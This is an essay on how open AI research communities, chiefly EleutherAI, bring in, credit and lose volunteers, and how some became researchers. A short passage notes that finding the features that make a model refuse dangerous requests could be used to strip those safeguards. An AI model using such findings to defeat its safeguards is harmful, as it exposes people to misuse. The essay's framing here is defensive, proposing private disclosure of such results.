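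Both can fairly claim some of the credit, as can Conjecture, where the idea began. Describing what each organisation provided would be more accurate than choosing one of them. The credit mattered for funding. EleutherAI's leaders had discussed this paper and two others with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research.

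Credit also matters to the authors, particularly those without a degree or job in the field. The September 2023 version lists Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs first, as equal contributors. The conference version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) lists Huben first. People who cite the paper by its first author therefore credit a different person depending on which version they found.

Volunteers can avoid many of these problems by discussing authorship when they join and writing down what they agree. Customs vary, so someone who spends two weeks cleaning data may expect to be an author while the lead expects to thank them in the acknowledgments. The agreement can change as people do more or less than they planned, but a message in the project channel gives everyone a record to refer to.

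### Small tasks and AI coding tools

Many contributors used to start with work that was useful but not very difficult, such as collecting data, fixing a minor fault or writing a script to draw graphs. Laurence Golding began at EleutherAI this way.

AI coding tools can now do most of this work in minutes. Explaining a task to a newcomer may take a project lead longer than having an AI agent do it. The bugs that remain in a shared tool tend to be harder, and a newcomer may have to read the code for a week or two before fixing one. Some of the checking has changed too. Riggs's inspection of 70 features took over two hours and would have suited a careful beginner, but language models were already describing features automatically in the same project.

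The same tools make it much easier to run a first experiment. A biologist who can barely program can now test an idea about a language model in an afternoon, without first persuading a programmer to help. However, a working program is now weaker evidence that a newcomer understands the problem or will still be contributing next month. Project leads can learn more by asking why the newcomer chose a particular comparison, or which result would have changed the newcomer's mind.

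Trying to prove a result wrong is probably now the best kind of small task for newcomers. An AI agent can run the tests, but someone still has to notice, for example, that a feature for mathematical dollar signs might also respond to prices. Agents can also suggest such alternatives, often good ones, so people may not do this work for long. For now, it gives newcomers practice in a skill they will need as researchers and a useful result to post in the channel.

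### The Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI's five-week online *Summer of Open AI Research* offers a more structured route into projects on the same server. Mentors first propose projects, then participants apply, prepare for their project and give short talks to the other groups during and at the end of the programme.

Anyone may apply to the programme, and one of its central aims is to give people outside academia their first experience of research. But EleutherAI selects applicants on their ability to contribute to a project, and nearly every project requires some experience with Python.

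The 2026 round offered 16 projects. EleutherAI grouped nine under interpretability, three under safety and four under applications, including a singing synthesiser and a simulator for drone footage. Several of the interpretability projects were mainly about astronomy. The projects had room for 26 to 71 people in total, and most called for 10 to 30 hours a week.

One project follows from the sparse autoencoder research. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI asked participants to train the same kind of autoencoder several times from different random starting points and measure how many features the resulting autoencoders shared. In 2023, Riggs had treated agreement between two autoencoders as a sign that a feature was real. Later studies disagree about how many features such autoencoders share, and the participants were to find out why. It is a good first project because it has a clear method and earlier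 results to compare with, and the findings would be useful whether the overlap was high or low.

In a safety project, Mika Okamoto and Ansel Erol of Georgia Tech studied whether AI agents follow rules they say they will follow. Participants built mock tools, such as one for placing an order, and gave an agent a task that included a rule. The agent first stated what it intended to do and then used the tools, so participants could compare its words with its actions. The mentors offered co-authorship to anyone who contributed substantially.

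By December 2026, EleutherAI had listed three workshop papers from that year's round. Workshops generally accept shorter and more preliminary work than main conferences. One paper was about inoculation prompting, which adds instructions during training to keep a model from picking up unwanted traits, and the other two were about astronomy. Three papers from 16 projects is a respectable result for a programme lasting a few months, and more may follow, since several projects at first planned only a blog post or a software release.

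The number of places a project advertises is at best a rough guide to how many people take part. The project that connected astronomical data to language models advertised one or two places, but its paper has 14 authors. Five were mentors, and some of the other nine may have been outside collaborators.

Projects in the 2025 round covered automatic interpretation of a model's features, the effects of different ways of splitting text into tokens, and prompts that reduce false statements. Some groups kept working on papers after the five weeks ended. Participants quoted by EleutherAI speak warmly of their mentors, and one learned to read papers critically and design experiments systematically. EleutherAI chose these comments for a page advertising the programme, so they illustrate good experiences but don't show how common those were.

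#### Why add applications to an open community?

Anyone can join the community and read its conversations, since extra readers add no work. Its projects choose among applicants because a mentor can work closely with only a few people. In 2026, Paulo alone led three projects and co-led a fourth, which together had room for 6 to 12 participants.

Applications also let people plan. A mentor who knows that three people have promised 15 hours a week can design a project for three people. On the open server, ten might express interest and two might do the work. Participants get a question already judged suitable, so they don't have to invent one or interrupt strangers to ask for a task. This may suit people who would never message a project lead without an invitation. The weeks of preparation give participants time to learn an unfamiliar code base, which is more important now that the easy programming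 tasks have gone.

The drawback is that the programme selects its participants, which the community was built partly to avoid. Applicants who already have a public portfolio are probably more likely to get in, and anyone rejected returns to the open server and the difficulties the programme was meant to solve. Still, the two routes work better together than either would alone. A rejected applicant can follow the channels and join another project, which is rarely possible after a rejection from a university.

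### Volunteers who drift away

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping volunteers is difficult. Some are enthusiastic at first and then gradually do less. Others deliver their work very late or not at all, which holds up everyone else. Volunteers rarely say they are leaving, so the lead may wait weeks before finding a replacement.

Suppose a project needs one piece of work from each of five people, and each person has an 80% chance of finishing. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five finish is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so most projects of this kind would fail even though each volunteer is fairly reliable.

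The best remedy is to divide the work so that the project doesn't need every piece. In the sparse autoencoder paper, the automatic descriptions, the experiment on names and the study of individual features were largely separate results. If one had failed, the others could still have made a shorter paper. It also helps if volunteers can leave without embarrassment. If the lead asks every two weeks whether people still have time, some will admit that they don't, which is much more useful than silence.

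In 2022, EleutherAI said it had been lucky to have motivated members and projects that attracted attention, and that it needed better ways to reward good work. It has since hired staff, who can finish a project after volunteers leave, but most open communities can't afford staff.

Many projects stop for other reasons. The idea may be wrong, or the lead may have expected others to do the research. A project that has tested a bad idea ought to stop, and its work is wasted mainly when nobody writes down what happened. Several of the summer projects plan for this by naming a smaller result in advance. For example, the mentor of the project on inoculation prompting allowed for a report on negative or partial results if the method predicted nothing.

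### Ideas that others publish first

An open channel also lets competitors read about an experiment before it is finished. Phang and colleagues worry particularly about industry laboratories and well-funded academic groups, which can carry out an idea faster than volunteers. EleutherAI has tried to establish who was first by writing blog posts about findings it doesn't plan to publish formally, and by citing its members' own tweets in papers. Phang and colleagues admit that this isn't always enough.

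Losing an idea this way is harder for a newcomer than for an established institute. EleutherAI has many other papers, but for a student with none, the lost paper might have been the main evidence in a job application. On the other hand, a student who works alone may never finish the paper, and dated messages in a public channel at least show what a student did and when.

Another possible response is to contact the competing team. During the sparse autoencoder project, researchers at Anthropic were working on the same method, and one of them had also repeated Conjecture's first experiment. According to Ewart's CV, Ewart helped coordinate with the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI on similar research. Anthropic published a larger study within weeks of the volunteers' paper and cited it. Cunningham later worked on the method at Anthropic, co-writing *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*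 with Conerly and others. Contacting a competitor doesn't always go this well, but a small team is unlikely to beat a large company by working in secret anyway.

### Findings that could be misused

Some findings can help people make AI safer but can also help people cause harm. For example, if a researcher discovers which features make a model refuse dangerous requests, developers could use the discovery to strengthen those features, but someone else could use it to remove them. If the researcher posted the discovery in a public channel, both would read about it at the same time.

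EleutherAI relies on its members' sense of responsibility, which is probably the only workable rule for ordinary conversation. This rule is weakest with newcomers, who may not realise that a result is dangerous until someone tells them. By then the result is public, and deleting the message won't help if others have copied it.

A server could reduce this risk without giving up public research. Its rules could list the kinds of finding that new members should show a project lead privately first, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards. The list would have to be short, because newcomers would lose much of what they came to see if members had to ask permission for every interesting result.

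### Did EleutherAI advance AI more than safety?

A broader criticism is that EleutherAI's first projects were capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and that such work leaves less time to make them safe. EleutherAI set out to build a public copy of GPT-3, released some of the largest open models of the time, and built datasets and tools that many other developers use.

At least one funder took this view. According to habryka and OliviaJ, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, turned down an application from EleutherAI because the group's work seemed to be mostly capabilities research. The fund told Connor Leahy that it would be interested in supporting alignment research by some of the same people. It later supported Riggs, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper.

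EleutherAI mainly defends itself with its original argument that outsiders can study large models properly only if somebody publishes some. Phang and colleagues add that EleutherAI took alignment more seriously than comparable open groups, with its own blog series and a reading group. But they acknowledge that in 2022 it had not yet published its interpretability research, while its large models had been available for some time.

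The sparse autoencoder paper partly supports the defence. It relied on models and data that EleutherAI had released, without which a small group of volunteers would have had a much harder start. However, the models it used had 70 million and 410 million parameters, and EleutherAI's largest early model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about fifty times the size of the larger one. The paper is therefore a good argument for publishing small models with full training details, but a weaker one for trying to match the largest commercial models.

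Some safety questions do require larger models, because small ones can't plan or deceive well enough to study. How much harm the early releases did depends on what other developers would have published without them, which is hard to know. The criticism seems reasonable for the first two years, when EleutherAI mainly built models. It applies much less to the institute's later work, which mostly aims to understand models and make them harder to misuse.

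## Who is overlooked

Everyone on a project team got an answer at some point, but many newcomers don't. The best figures on how many come from Usenet. *Talk to me* (Arguello, Butler and colleagues, 2006) followed 6,172 messages in eight Usenet groups and found that 27% received no response. Newcomers were less likely to get a reply, which fits the later finding by Burke and colleagues that 39% of newcomers' messages went unanswered.

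*Beyond Information* (Kraut, Wang and colleagues, 2008), a larger study by several of the same researchers, complicates this. It tracked 28,869 people from their first message in one of 98 Usenet groups. Across 30,508 messages that opened a discussion, people who had posted more often before were no more likely to get a reply. The two results may differ because everyone in the larger sample had joined within 22 months, so it left out the long-standing members whom others may answer most reliably. If so, a newcomer does not get much more attention by posting a few more times.

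### Do people leave because nobody answered?

Newcomers who get no reply usually don't come back. In Burke and colleagues' sample, 16.7% of newcomers whose first message went unanswered posted in the group again, compared with 45.5% of those who got at least one reply. Kraut and colleagues found that 69% of newcomers posted on only one day. A month later, 12% of people whose messages had received no replies were still taking part, compared with 31% of those who had received three or more.

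These gaps are large, but they don't show that people left because nobody replied. Someone who writes a careful message about a subject they love is more likely both to get an answer and to stay. Part of the gap Burke and colleagues found may be automatic, because a newcomer who is asked "which version are you using?" has to post again to answer. Elisabeth Joyce and Robert Kraut found a smaller difference in 2006 among 2,777 newcomers to six newsgroups. About 56% of those who got a reply posted again, compared with 44% of those who didn't. They warned that their study was not an experiment and could not establish the cause.

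Better evidence comes from mydealz, a German site where members post bargains and others comment on them. Members often attacked newcomers for small mistakes, such as leaving out the shipping cost. In October 2016, the site added a note above the comment box on each member's first post. The note told readers that this was the person's first deal and asked them to offer tips or just say thank you.

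*Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities* (Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues, 2025) compared newcomers' posts in the 90 days before and after the site introduced the note with posts by experienced members, which never carried it, since a general rise in activity would have affected both groups. Newcomers' posts received 54% more comments than they otherwise would have, and the comments were slightly more positive. Newcomers were also 10% more likely to post another deal within a year.

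So the way members treat newcomers seems to influence whether they return, but by much less than the Usenet gaps suggest. The comparison is rough, because about 94% of newcomers' posts on mydealz received at least one comment, so the note mainly added comments to posts that already had some. We therefore can't tell from it how much a first reply would affect someone who would otherwise have had none. Still, differences between people probably explain a good part of the Usenet gaps.

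The note did not improve the quality of newcomers' later posts. Pethig and colleagues suggest that the friendlier comments contained little that would help people find better bargains. They also quote a Stack Overflow user who said they had learned from downvotes to include enough detail. Informative feedback matters more for research than for shopping, and a server that became friendlier but no more informative might keep more newcomers without teaching them anything.

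Criticism doesn't necessarily drive newcomers away. *Predicting length of membership in online community "Everything2" using feedback* used almost ten years of records from Everything2, a site where members write and rate short articles. It found that feedback on a person's first contribution was the strongest factor explaining how long they stayed. One negative response made no significant difference, but several in a row made people less likely to stay. This is a correlation, and people who write several bad articles may leave for other reasons.

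### Women on Stack Overflow

Most research on who benefits less from technical communities is about women, and much of it is about Stack Overflow. Ford, Smith and colleagues (2016) report in *Paradise Unplugged* that women made up 5.8% of the site's contributors. Women held about a quarter of computing jobs in the United States at the time, so the shortage of women in the profession only partly explains their low share on the site.

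Ford and colleagues interviewed 22 women and identified 14 barriers to taking part. Some of the women had never posted on the site, and one was among its 100 highest-ranked users. Twenty found it hard to turn their problem into a question that strangers could understand, often because they couldn't publish their employer's code. Eighteen feared harsh criticism, 17 lacked time, and 13 doubted that they knew enough to help anyone. One said that reading some of the comments "feels like I'm walking into a boy's club".

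Ford and colleagues interviewed only women, so the interviews can't show which barriers affect women more than men, and the researchers don't claim that only women face them. They then surveyed 1,470 developers, 134 of them women. Three barriers stood out for women: not knowing about the site's features, feeling intimidated by the size of the community, and doubting their own qualifications.

#### Who gets the points

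Stack Overflow users earn reputation points when others vote for their questions and answers. In *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow*, May, Wachs and Hannak (2018) compared 10,571 users who were probably women with the same number who were probably men. The average woman had about half as many points as the average man.

Women asked more questions and men gave more answers. At the time, the site gave ten points for each vote for an answer and five for each vote for a question, which favored men. Men also received more points per answer, even after May and colleagues adjusted for factors such as length of membership, while women received more per question. The measured differences did not explain 11% of the gap in points. When May and colleagues recalculated everyone's points with equal rewards for questions and answers, the gap in the averages halved and the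 median woman moved slightly ahead of the median man. Men stayed ahead on average because they held most of the very high scores.

The study used a program to guess each person's gender from their name and location, and a manual check agreed with only 84% of the program's guesses for women. The study also had to leave out users whose names didn't indicate a gender, and these may include women avoiding harassment. A more serious weakness for a study of neglect is that it included only people with at least 100 points, so anyone who asked one question, got no reply and left was not counted.

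A later study by S. J. Brooke, which Zeldman (2022) quotes in *Gender Bias and Reputation on Stack Overflow*, draws a harsher conclusion. Brooke argues that women "are not disadvantaged by their own actions" and that the scoring system conceals sexism. The disagreement is partly about words. May and colleagues use a rule that awards more points for answers to explain the gap, while Brooke treats the rule as part of the unfairness. Neither view depends on users deliberately voting against women. The extra points that men's answers earn could reflect bias, the subjects men choose or the quality of the answers.

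Most research servers have no points system, but their members still build reputations. People tend to remember who answered a hard question better than who asked a good one, even though the question may have exposed a flaw in an experiment. Project leads could correct some of this with very little effort by thanking people by name for useful questions.

Having other women around may help too. In *Someone Like Me*, a 2017 study of the same site, Ford, Harkins and Parnin found that women were more likely to engage with a discussion if they saw other women in it. The few women on a server may therefore influence whether other women speak. This is a reason to invite women to present at reading groups, though asking the same few every time would wear them out.

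AI safety servers don't appear to publish figures, for women or any other group, on who asks questions, who gets answers or who leaves. The Stack Overflow results are a reason to check, but they can't substitute for data from these servers.

### Language, time zones and resources

The evidence on people writing in a second language is much weaker. The Usenet studies measured how complicated messages were, but not whether English was the writer's first language. Ravid and Rafaeli analysed more than 2.65 million messages in 600 groups and found that when a group became overloaded, people tended to answer simpler messages. Arguello and colleagues also found that simpler language attracted more replies, but Kraut and colleagues found that messages with longer sentences were slightly more likely to get a reply.

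Short, plain sentences are probably not a handicap for newcomers who write in a second language. They are more likely to struggle when readers have to read their questions twice, and in live meetings, where they may still be translating the last remark when the conversation moves on. Chatbots can now translate a question well, but moderators who distrust chatbot prose may respond less warmly to the corrected version than to the original with its mistakes.

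Time zones cause a different problem. Nine in the morning in Jakarta is late evening in New York, so if most of the people who could answer live in North America, a question posted then may scroll out of sight before they wake up. If somebody does reply to ask which model the newcomer used, the newcomer may be asleep. Three exchanges that would take two people in the same city an afternoon would take people on opposite sides of the world three days.

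Live sessions are even harder to share across time zones. One group in the community run by Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, meets at 11 a.m. in New York, which is 8:30 p.m. in India and midnight in Tokyo. Cohere Labs also has regional groups for Africa and Asia, which meet at reasonable hours for their members but may have fewer experts in any one subject. Alternating between two meeting times would spread the inconvenience more fairly, but each session would be smaller.

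#### Compute and free evenings

A newcomer needs some compute to get more. EleutherAI shares its processors with projects that have a definite plan, and other members are more likely to join a project that has a first result. Someone with a fast graphics card can produce that result at home, but others have to choose a question that a free online notebook can handle. Interpretability research on small models keeps this gap fairly narrow. Paid AI coding tools may be widening it again, because a subscription that is cheap for an engineer in California can be a serious expense for a student in Lagos.

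Lack of free time is probably the larger obstacle for people with jobs or children, and it is easy to mistake for lack of interest. Cohere Labs gives its most frequent contributors the role of "Regular", but frequency partly measures how much free time a person has. A parent who finds one important bug a month would not earn the role. Tasks without fixed meetings or short deadlines suit such people better, if the project can wait.

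### How newcomers give up quietly

In 2025, a participant in several Discord research groups listed the ways they had seen newcomers drop out. The list is based on one person's observations and doesn't include counts, and the groups mostly did general AI research rather than safety research.

Some newcomers looked at the projects, decided they were all too difficult and left, though one participant thought a week's work would have been enough for them to help. Others never asked for help because they felt like impostors. People new to Discord found the number of channels overwhelming. Some projects attracted no one because their descriptions were too poor to show what help was needed, and the people who had posted them left as well.

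The interviews with women on Stack Overflow closely parallel several of these observations. Ten of the 22 interviewees felt that others had already answered all the easy questions, and nine felt intimidated by the size of the community. Agreement between two such different sources makes the observations more credible, though it doesn't show how often each problem occurs on an AI safety server.

The participant also noticed that many people join and do nothing, and attributed this partly to work ethic. That explanation seems too quick. Joining a server takes two clicks, so many people probably join out of curiosity and find that it isn't for them, which is no loss to anyone. Others are reading and may post in six months. An observer can't tell either group from people who wanted to help but couldn't see how.

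Open-source software projects, where strangers write code together, have the same difficulties. In 2015, Igor Steinmacher and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of newcomers to these projects and identified 15 barriers. Some were social, such as waiting too long for an answer. Others were practical, such as outdated instructions, trouble getting the software to run and difficulty finding a suitable first task, and a friendlier welcome would not fix these. According to a study that Kraut and colleagues cite, about three quarters of the projects on the hosting site SourceForge never gained a new participant after their owners listed them.

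Of these problems, a badly described task is the easiest for a project lead to prevent. A newcomer learns almost nothing from "Help wanted with evaluation." They can judge whether they are able to do the task if the lead instead writes, "Run this script on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and post the graph; it should take about two hours and needs no graphics card." The specific description also helps people who think everything is too hard, because it lets them find out that they were wrong.

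### People missing from the records

A server's administrators can count messages, replies and the people who wrote them, but not the questions that people decided not to ask. Kraut and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their data, which contain nothing about what each person did before their first message.

Some readers don't appear on the membership list. Kim, Klein-Balajee and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Party That Never Stops* that Discord lets people read the channels of some public servers without joining. They interviewed 25 users aged 15 to 24, many of whom valued being able to watch a community before anyone noticed them. But everyone in the study had made at least one friend on Discord, so it could not include people who watched, felt unwelcome and left.

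People who don't post can make a server look better than it is. Suppose 50 beginners and 50 experienced researchers each post a question, and 40% of the beginners and 80% of the researchers get an answer, for an overall reply rate of 60%. If the server then becomes so intimidating that 40 of the beginners stay silent, at the same rates 44 of the remaining 60 questions get an answer, and the overall rate rises to 73%. An administrator who watched only the overall rate would conclude that the server had become more helpful.

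Administrators would do better to track how many newcomers post within, say, a month of joining, alongside the reply rate. They could also write to a random 50 people who joined recently and haven't posted, and ask what they had hoped to find. Few would answer, and those who have already left would be hard to reach, but even ten replies might reveal a broken link or a confusing rule. Requiring everyone to introduce themselves would produce tidier records but put off people who want to look around first.

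### What might help

Several remedies are plausible, but they differ a lot in supporting evidence and in how much work they create. The times in the table are rough estimates for a server where newcomers ask about 30 questions a week.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Cost to volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| A label on first posts | More comments and slightly more returns on mydealz | An hour or two to set up, then more replies to write |
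| Personal greetings | Correlations on Usenet | A minute or two for each newcomer |
| Beginner channels and sessions | Mixed results from programmes on Wikipedia | Several hours a month for each organiser |
| Named contacts | Studies showing that people respond better to direct requests | A few hours a week, all for one or two people |
| Sweeps for unanswered questions | None; researchers have only proposed them | About two hours a week |

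The label has the best evidence and takes the least effort. On Discord, a member's highest role sets the colour of their name, so a bot could give people a "new here" role until they have posted a few times. The result from mydealz may not carry over, because answering a research question takes knowledge that thanking a stranger for a bargain does not. A label might also make some newcomers feel conspicuous, so they should be able to remove it.

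The value of greetings is harder to judge. A committee of Wikipedia volunteers writes personal welcomes to new editors, and Kraut and colleagues think that automatic messages would do much less. Their Usenet data give some support to a warm tone, since people stayed longer after replies that used "we" and left sooner after replies that used "you". But replies with a lot of "you" may often be requests for missing details, such as one complaining that the newcomer hadn't shown any code, so the words themselves may not matter. Replies from very active members were also associated with longer stays. Greeting people after their first message would take much less work than greeting everyone who joins, and would give the greeter something specific to respond to.

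Beginner sessions can reach people who would never post in a research channel. Cohere Labs has a channel for beginners in research and a monthly session where three to five speakers present and discuss research ideas, partly to find collaborators. To keep the number of channels manageable, it tells new members to choose roles that match their interests and mute the other channels. Volunteers lead the programmes with support from paid staff, which most open communities don't have.

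Pethig and colleagues describe two Wikipedia programmes. In one, students who edited articles as a class assignment were twice as likely as other newcomers to continue, and their edits were better. The other, an interactive game that taught people to edit, was popular but made no detectable difference to their later activity. The class had a teacher and a real task, so a beginner session that ends with everyone attempting a small piece of actual research would probably work better than a tour of the server. However, the students may already have differed from other newcomers.

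A named contact keeps people from leaving a question for somebody else to answer. However, one generous person may end up answering everything and then quit. A weekly rota would protect them, and the contact's job can be limited to finding the right person to answer. The low uptake of Stack Overflow's mentoring scheme suggests that many newcomers won't approach a contact even when invited, so the contact may need to approach them.

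The main attraction of a sweep, in which somebody regularly looks for unanswered questions, is that the newcomer doesn't have to do anything. Kraut and colleagues proposed in 2008 that a program could find such messages and forward each one to a recently active member who had written about the subject. That was ambitious then, but an AI agent could do it cheaply now. Almost all Usenet messages that got a reply got it within a day, so a daily sweep would catch most neglected questions while their authors might still be around, without bothering people about questions that others were about to answer.

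If 12 of the 30 weekly questions go unanswered and each needs ten minutes, the sweep takes two hours a week. It seems better for the agent to find each question and the likely expert, and for a person to write at least a short reply. The agent could write the answers faster, but a newcomer who wanted only a chatbot's answer could have got one without joining, and the agent's reply would not show them that anyone on the server had noticed them.

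A server could test this properly by sweeping a random half of its unanswered questions and counting how many people from each half post again. If a sweep raised the share who return from 17% to 25%, the test would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 unanswered questions a week, one server would need more than a year to reach that number, so several communities would have to run the same test and combine their results.

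## Contributors who became researchers

Some people who began as volunteers in open research communities now do research for a living. The best documented came through EleutherAI. Their careers are not equally informative, because someone who founded the community or was already a working mathematician had less to gain from it than an undergraduate who arrived knowing nobody.

### Founders and people with careers already under way

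Connor Leahy was a student in 2019 when he built a system in his dormitory room for training a model similar to GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was then withholding. He co-founded EleutherAI the next year. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and he ran it until 2026. That March he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, as its US director.

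In EleutherAI's second retrospective, from early 2023, Leahy called the community "invaluable in allowing me to gain the skills and friendships" he needed for what he did next. He is probably right, but he had worked on training large language models before the server existed, so his career isn't evidence of what the server does for beginners.

Sid Black, another founder, was first author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper and then left with Leahy to start Conjecture. Leo Gao, the third founder, was first author of the Pile paper and later joined OpenAI's interpretability team.

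A friend introduced Stella Biderman to EleutherAI's server in the summer of 2020, partly to lift Biderman's spirits. Biderman was not a founder but is now the institute's executive director. Biderman also worked at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and, as a trained mathematician, was hardly a typical newcomer.

Established researchers also join to pursue a particular question. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models memorise their training data, explains in EleutherAI's *Naomi Saphra* that the attraction was a chance to understand the training process. People like Saphra make the community more useful to newcomers, but they don't count as researchers it produced.

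### Four newcomers

Shivanshu Purohit was one of EleutherAI's lurkers in 2020. A year later, Purohit told the group about finding a "first stable employment in no small part thanks to the friends I made" there. By early 2023, about two and a half years after first hearing of EleutherAI, Purohit was head of engineering at the new institute.

Eric Hallahan, the undergraduate who thought it couldn't hurt to stick around, co-authored the papers on GPT-NeoX-20B, the image-generation method VQGAN-CLIP and the Pythia models.

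Hailey Schoelkopf became a research scientist at EleutherAI in September 2022, at the start of her final year at Yale. According to her résumé (Schoelkopf, 2024), she co-led the creation of Pythia, trained its models on up to 256 processors at once, and became one of the lead maintainers of the Evaluation Harness. Within two years of taking the post, she had also worked on guides to teach people new to large models, including one on calculating how much memory and computing a training run needs.

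Mohammad Aflah Khan's route into EleutherAI is the easiest to copy. Khan, a computer science student in Delhi, was using the Pythia models for a project that never reached a solid conclusion. Khan noticed a request on the models' GitHub page for help measuring their social biases and took it on. Khan told EleutherAI in 2023 that researchers whose papers Khan had admired turned out to be on the server, "just hanging out", and that this was a reason to help with other projects too.

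The Pythia paper included the bias measurements. In July 2023 Khan gave a talk on Pythia at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. The next month Khan began an internship there under the researcher who had hosted the talk, and by April 2024 it had become a full-time job as a research software engineer. Khan is now also on EleutherAI's technical staff.

Khan was new to the server, but by the time of that first contribution had already spent more than a year in a university laboratory, co-written a conference paper, and spent a summer writing code for a widely used machine learning library through a Google programme for open-source developers.

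All four of these newcomers are among the Pythia paper's 13 authors, which makes them a poor sample. Pythia succeeded and people still use it, so its authors are easy to find. Someone who worked equally hard in 2022 on a project that failed would have learned some of the same things, but they would have had no paper to show for it, and nobody would have thought to interview them.

### Organisations that members founded

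By early 2023, three groups had left EleutherAI to start their own organisations. Besides Conjecture, they included CarperAI, Louis Castricato's laboratory for training models on human preferences, which had begun inside EleutherAI. Tanishq Abraham started MedARC to work on medical uses of AI. OpenBioML, a server for machine learning in biology, also started as a spin-off, building on members' attempt to reproduce the protein program AlphaFold2. It later collaborated with researchers at Harvard and Columbia on a paper about how AlphaFold2 learns.

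According to EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022), Conjecture's founders and early staff were mostly former EleutherAI members. Leahy and Black had spent nearly two years watching how people on the EleutherAI server handled bugs, deadlines and criticism, so they could judge candidates on much more than an hour-long interview. Conjecture could also pay them, with money from investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

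Conjecture also hired outsiders, including Beren Millidge, who had been a postdoc at Oxford. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), he recalls getting into interpretability at the company and helping to "start the SAE boom", the wave of research on sparse autoencoders. The volunteers who took up that idea in 2023 did much of their work on EleutherAI's server, so the community benefited from the work of a company to which it had lost two of its founders.

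Conjecture was less successful when it set out to produce new researchers. In 2022, Adam Shimi ran an incubator there called Refine, which was meant to help people become independent researchers with their own agendas. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* concludes from Shimi's retrospective that Refine did not seem to reach its goals. One possible reason is that Refine asked people to come up with a whole research agenda, whereas Khan's first task at EleutherAI was one well-defined part of someone else's project.

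The EleutherAI Institute was the last organisation to come out of the server. Its leaders had concluded that few people could keep up serious research alongside a forty-hour job. When they announced the institute in 2023, they said that more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. Grants and donations funded the institute. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* names as funders the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the computing providers CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Friedman again.

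### How taking part could lead to a job

The most obvious explanation is that contributors learned skills employers wanted. When EleutherAI began, the largest open model of GPT-3's type had 1.5 billion parameters, according to The Decoder. Less than two years later, volunteers had trained one with 20 billion. Very few people outside a handful of companies had done anything similar, and a university could rarely have given an undergraduate 256 processors to practise on.

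Sometimes the newcomer had a skill that the community was short of. Janko Prester, a web designer and programmer, joined several projects because, as Prester put it, machine learning engineers despise the programming language JavaScript "while still needing it". In such cases, newcomers can contribute a web page and see research up close before they are good at research themselves.

Work on an open server also leaves evidence that an employer can check. The history of a public program includes the code somebody wrote, the objections other people raised and how the author dealt with them, which is more informative than the job title and brief self-description on a CV. Experience with the Evaluation Harness is especially useful because an interviewer may well have used the program. Two years of sorting out other people's bug reports is hard to fake, even with AI coding tools.

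Contributors also gain co-authors who can act as references. Khan co-wrote a 2025 conference paper with Saphra and ten others. A student in Delhi would otherwise have had trouble getting a reference from researchers known to employers in Germany or the United States. Long author lists are hard to interpret, though. Khan is the seventh of Pythia's 13 authors, and a reader could not easily tell from the paper how much Khan did. A co-author who can describe the work is probably worth more to a job applicant than the line on the CV.

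Purohit's job came through friends. Personal connections may be the most important mechanism, but they are also the hardest to count as a benefit to the field. If a laboratory fills its only vacancy with someone from the server instead of an equally good stranger, that person benefits but the number of researchers stays the same. New organisations do create posts, although some of their funders would have paid for other research if EleutherAI and Conjecture had never asked for funding.

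### Out of how many?

EleutherAI's server had about 22,000 members in early 2023. If 20 of them had become full-time researchers, that would be

20 / 22,000 ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in 1,100. This sounds hopeless, but most members never contributed anything or meant to. The share among people who worked on projects must be far higher. Nobody has published it, so the last two rows of the table rest on assumptions.

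| Who counts as having taken part | Number | Share, if 20 became full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the server | 22,000 | 0.09% |
| People who ever posted, if one member in ten did | 2,200 | 0.9% |
| Regular contributors, if there were as many as EleutherAI's 150 community researchers today | 150 | 13% |

The bottom row doesn't apply to every newcomer who intends to contribute regularly, because many of them never do. Under the table's assumptions, a random member has a 150 in 22,000 chance of becoming a regular contributor, and a regular contributor has a 20 in 150 chance of becoming a full-time researcher. Multiplying the two gives the 0.09% in the top row, which is lower than the bottom row's figure almost entirely because so few members become regular contributors.

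The figure of 20 may also overstate or understate how many members began their research careers on the server. EleutherAI counted regular contributors who were "now working full-time doing research", which The Decoder took to mean working for EleutherAI. If that is right, the count leaves out Gao and the former members at Conjecture. It may well include people who had research careers before they joined.

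Not all of these careers were in AI safety. Schoelkopf lists her interests as evaluating models, engineering large training runs and the science of making models bigger. The first is useful for safety, but the other two help anyone who wants to build a more powerful model.

The jobs may not last, either. EleutherAI's staff is smaller now than in 2023, when it had twenty-odd full-time researchers. The retrospective named Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner as the people who would run the institute, but of the three, only Biderman appears on EleutherAI's *Staff* page in December 2026. Schoelkopf and Hallahan aren't on it either. They may all still be in research, since people with their experience can easily find posts elsewhere, but a newcomer who wants a career at the institute itself is hoping for one of about 15 places.

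### Would they have become researchers anyway?

Phang and colleagues make the boldest claim for the community, that some people with minimal computer science backgrounds and no previous knowledge of research became core contributors or led projects within weeks. They call this anecdotal and give no names or count.

The claim that volunteers could quickly take on leading roles is believable. Much of the early work was collecting text, writing web pages and getting programs to run, and a capable person can become essential to that sort of work in a month. Learning to judge which experiments are worth doing takes longer, and a volunteer who leads a project after three weeks has not yet had to finish it. The claim is good evidence that the server let people start quickly, but fairly weak evidence about their later careers.

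#### Self-selection

Horace He, an AI researcher who took part in EleutherAI's first year, observed that many people volunteer, from undergraduates to established researchers, and that those who stay share only a wish to advance AI research. He meant this as praise for a place that ignores credentials, but it also describes a selection effect. The most persistent people stayed, and persistence helps in a research career whether or not someone spends time on Discord.

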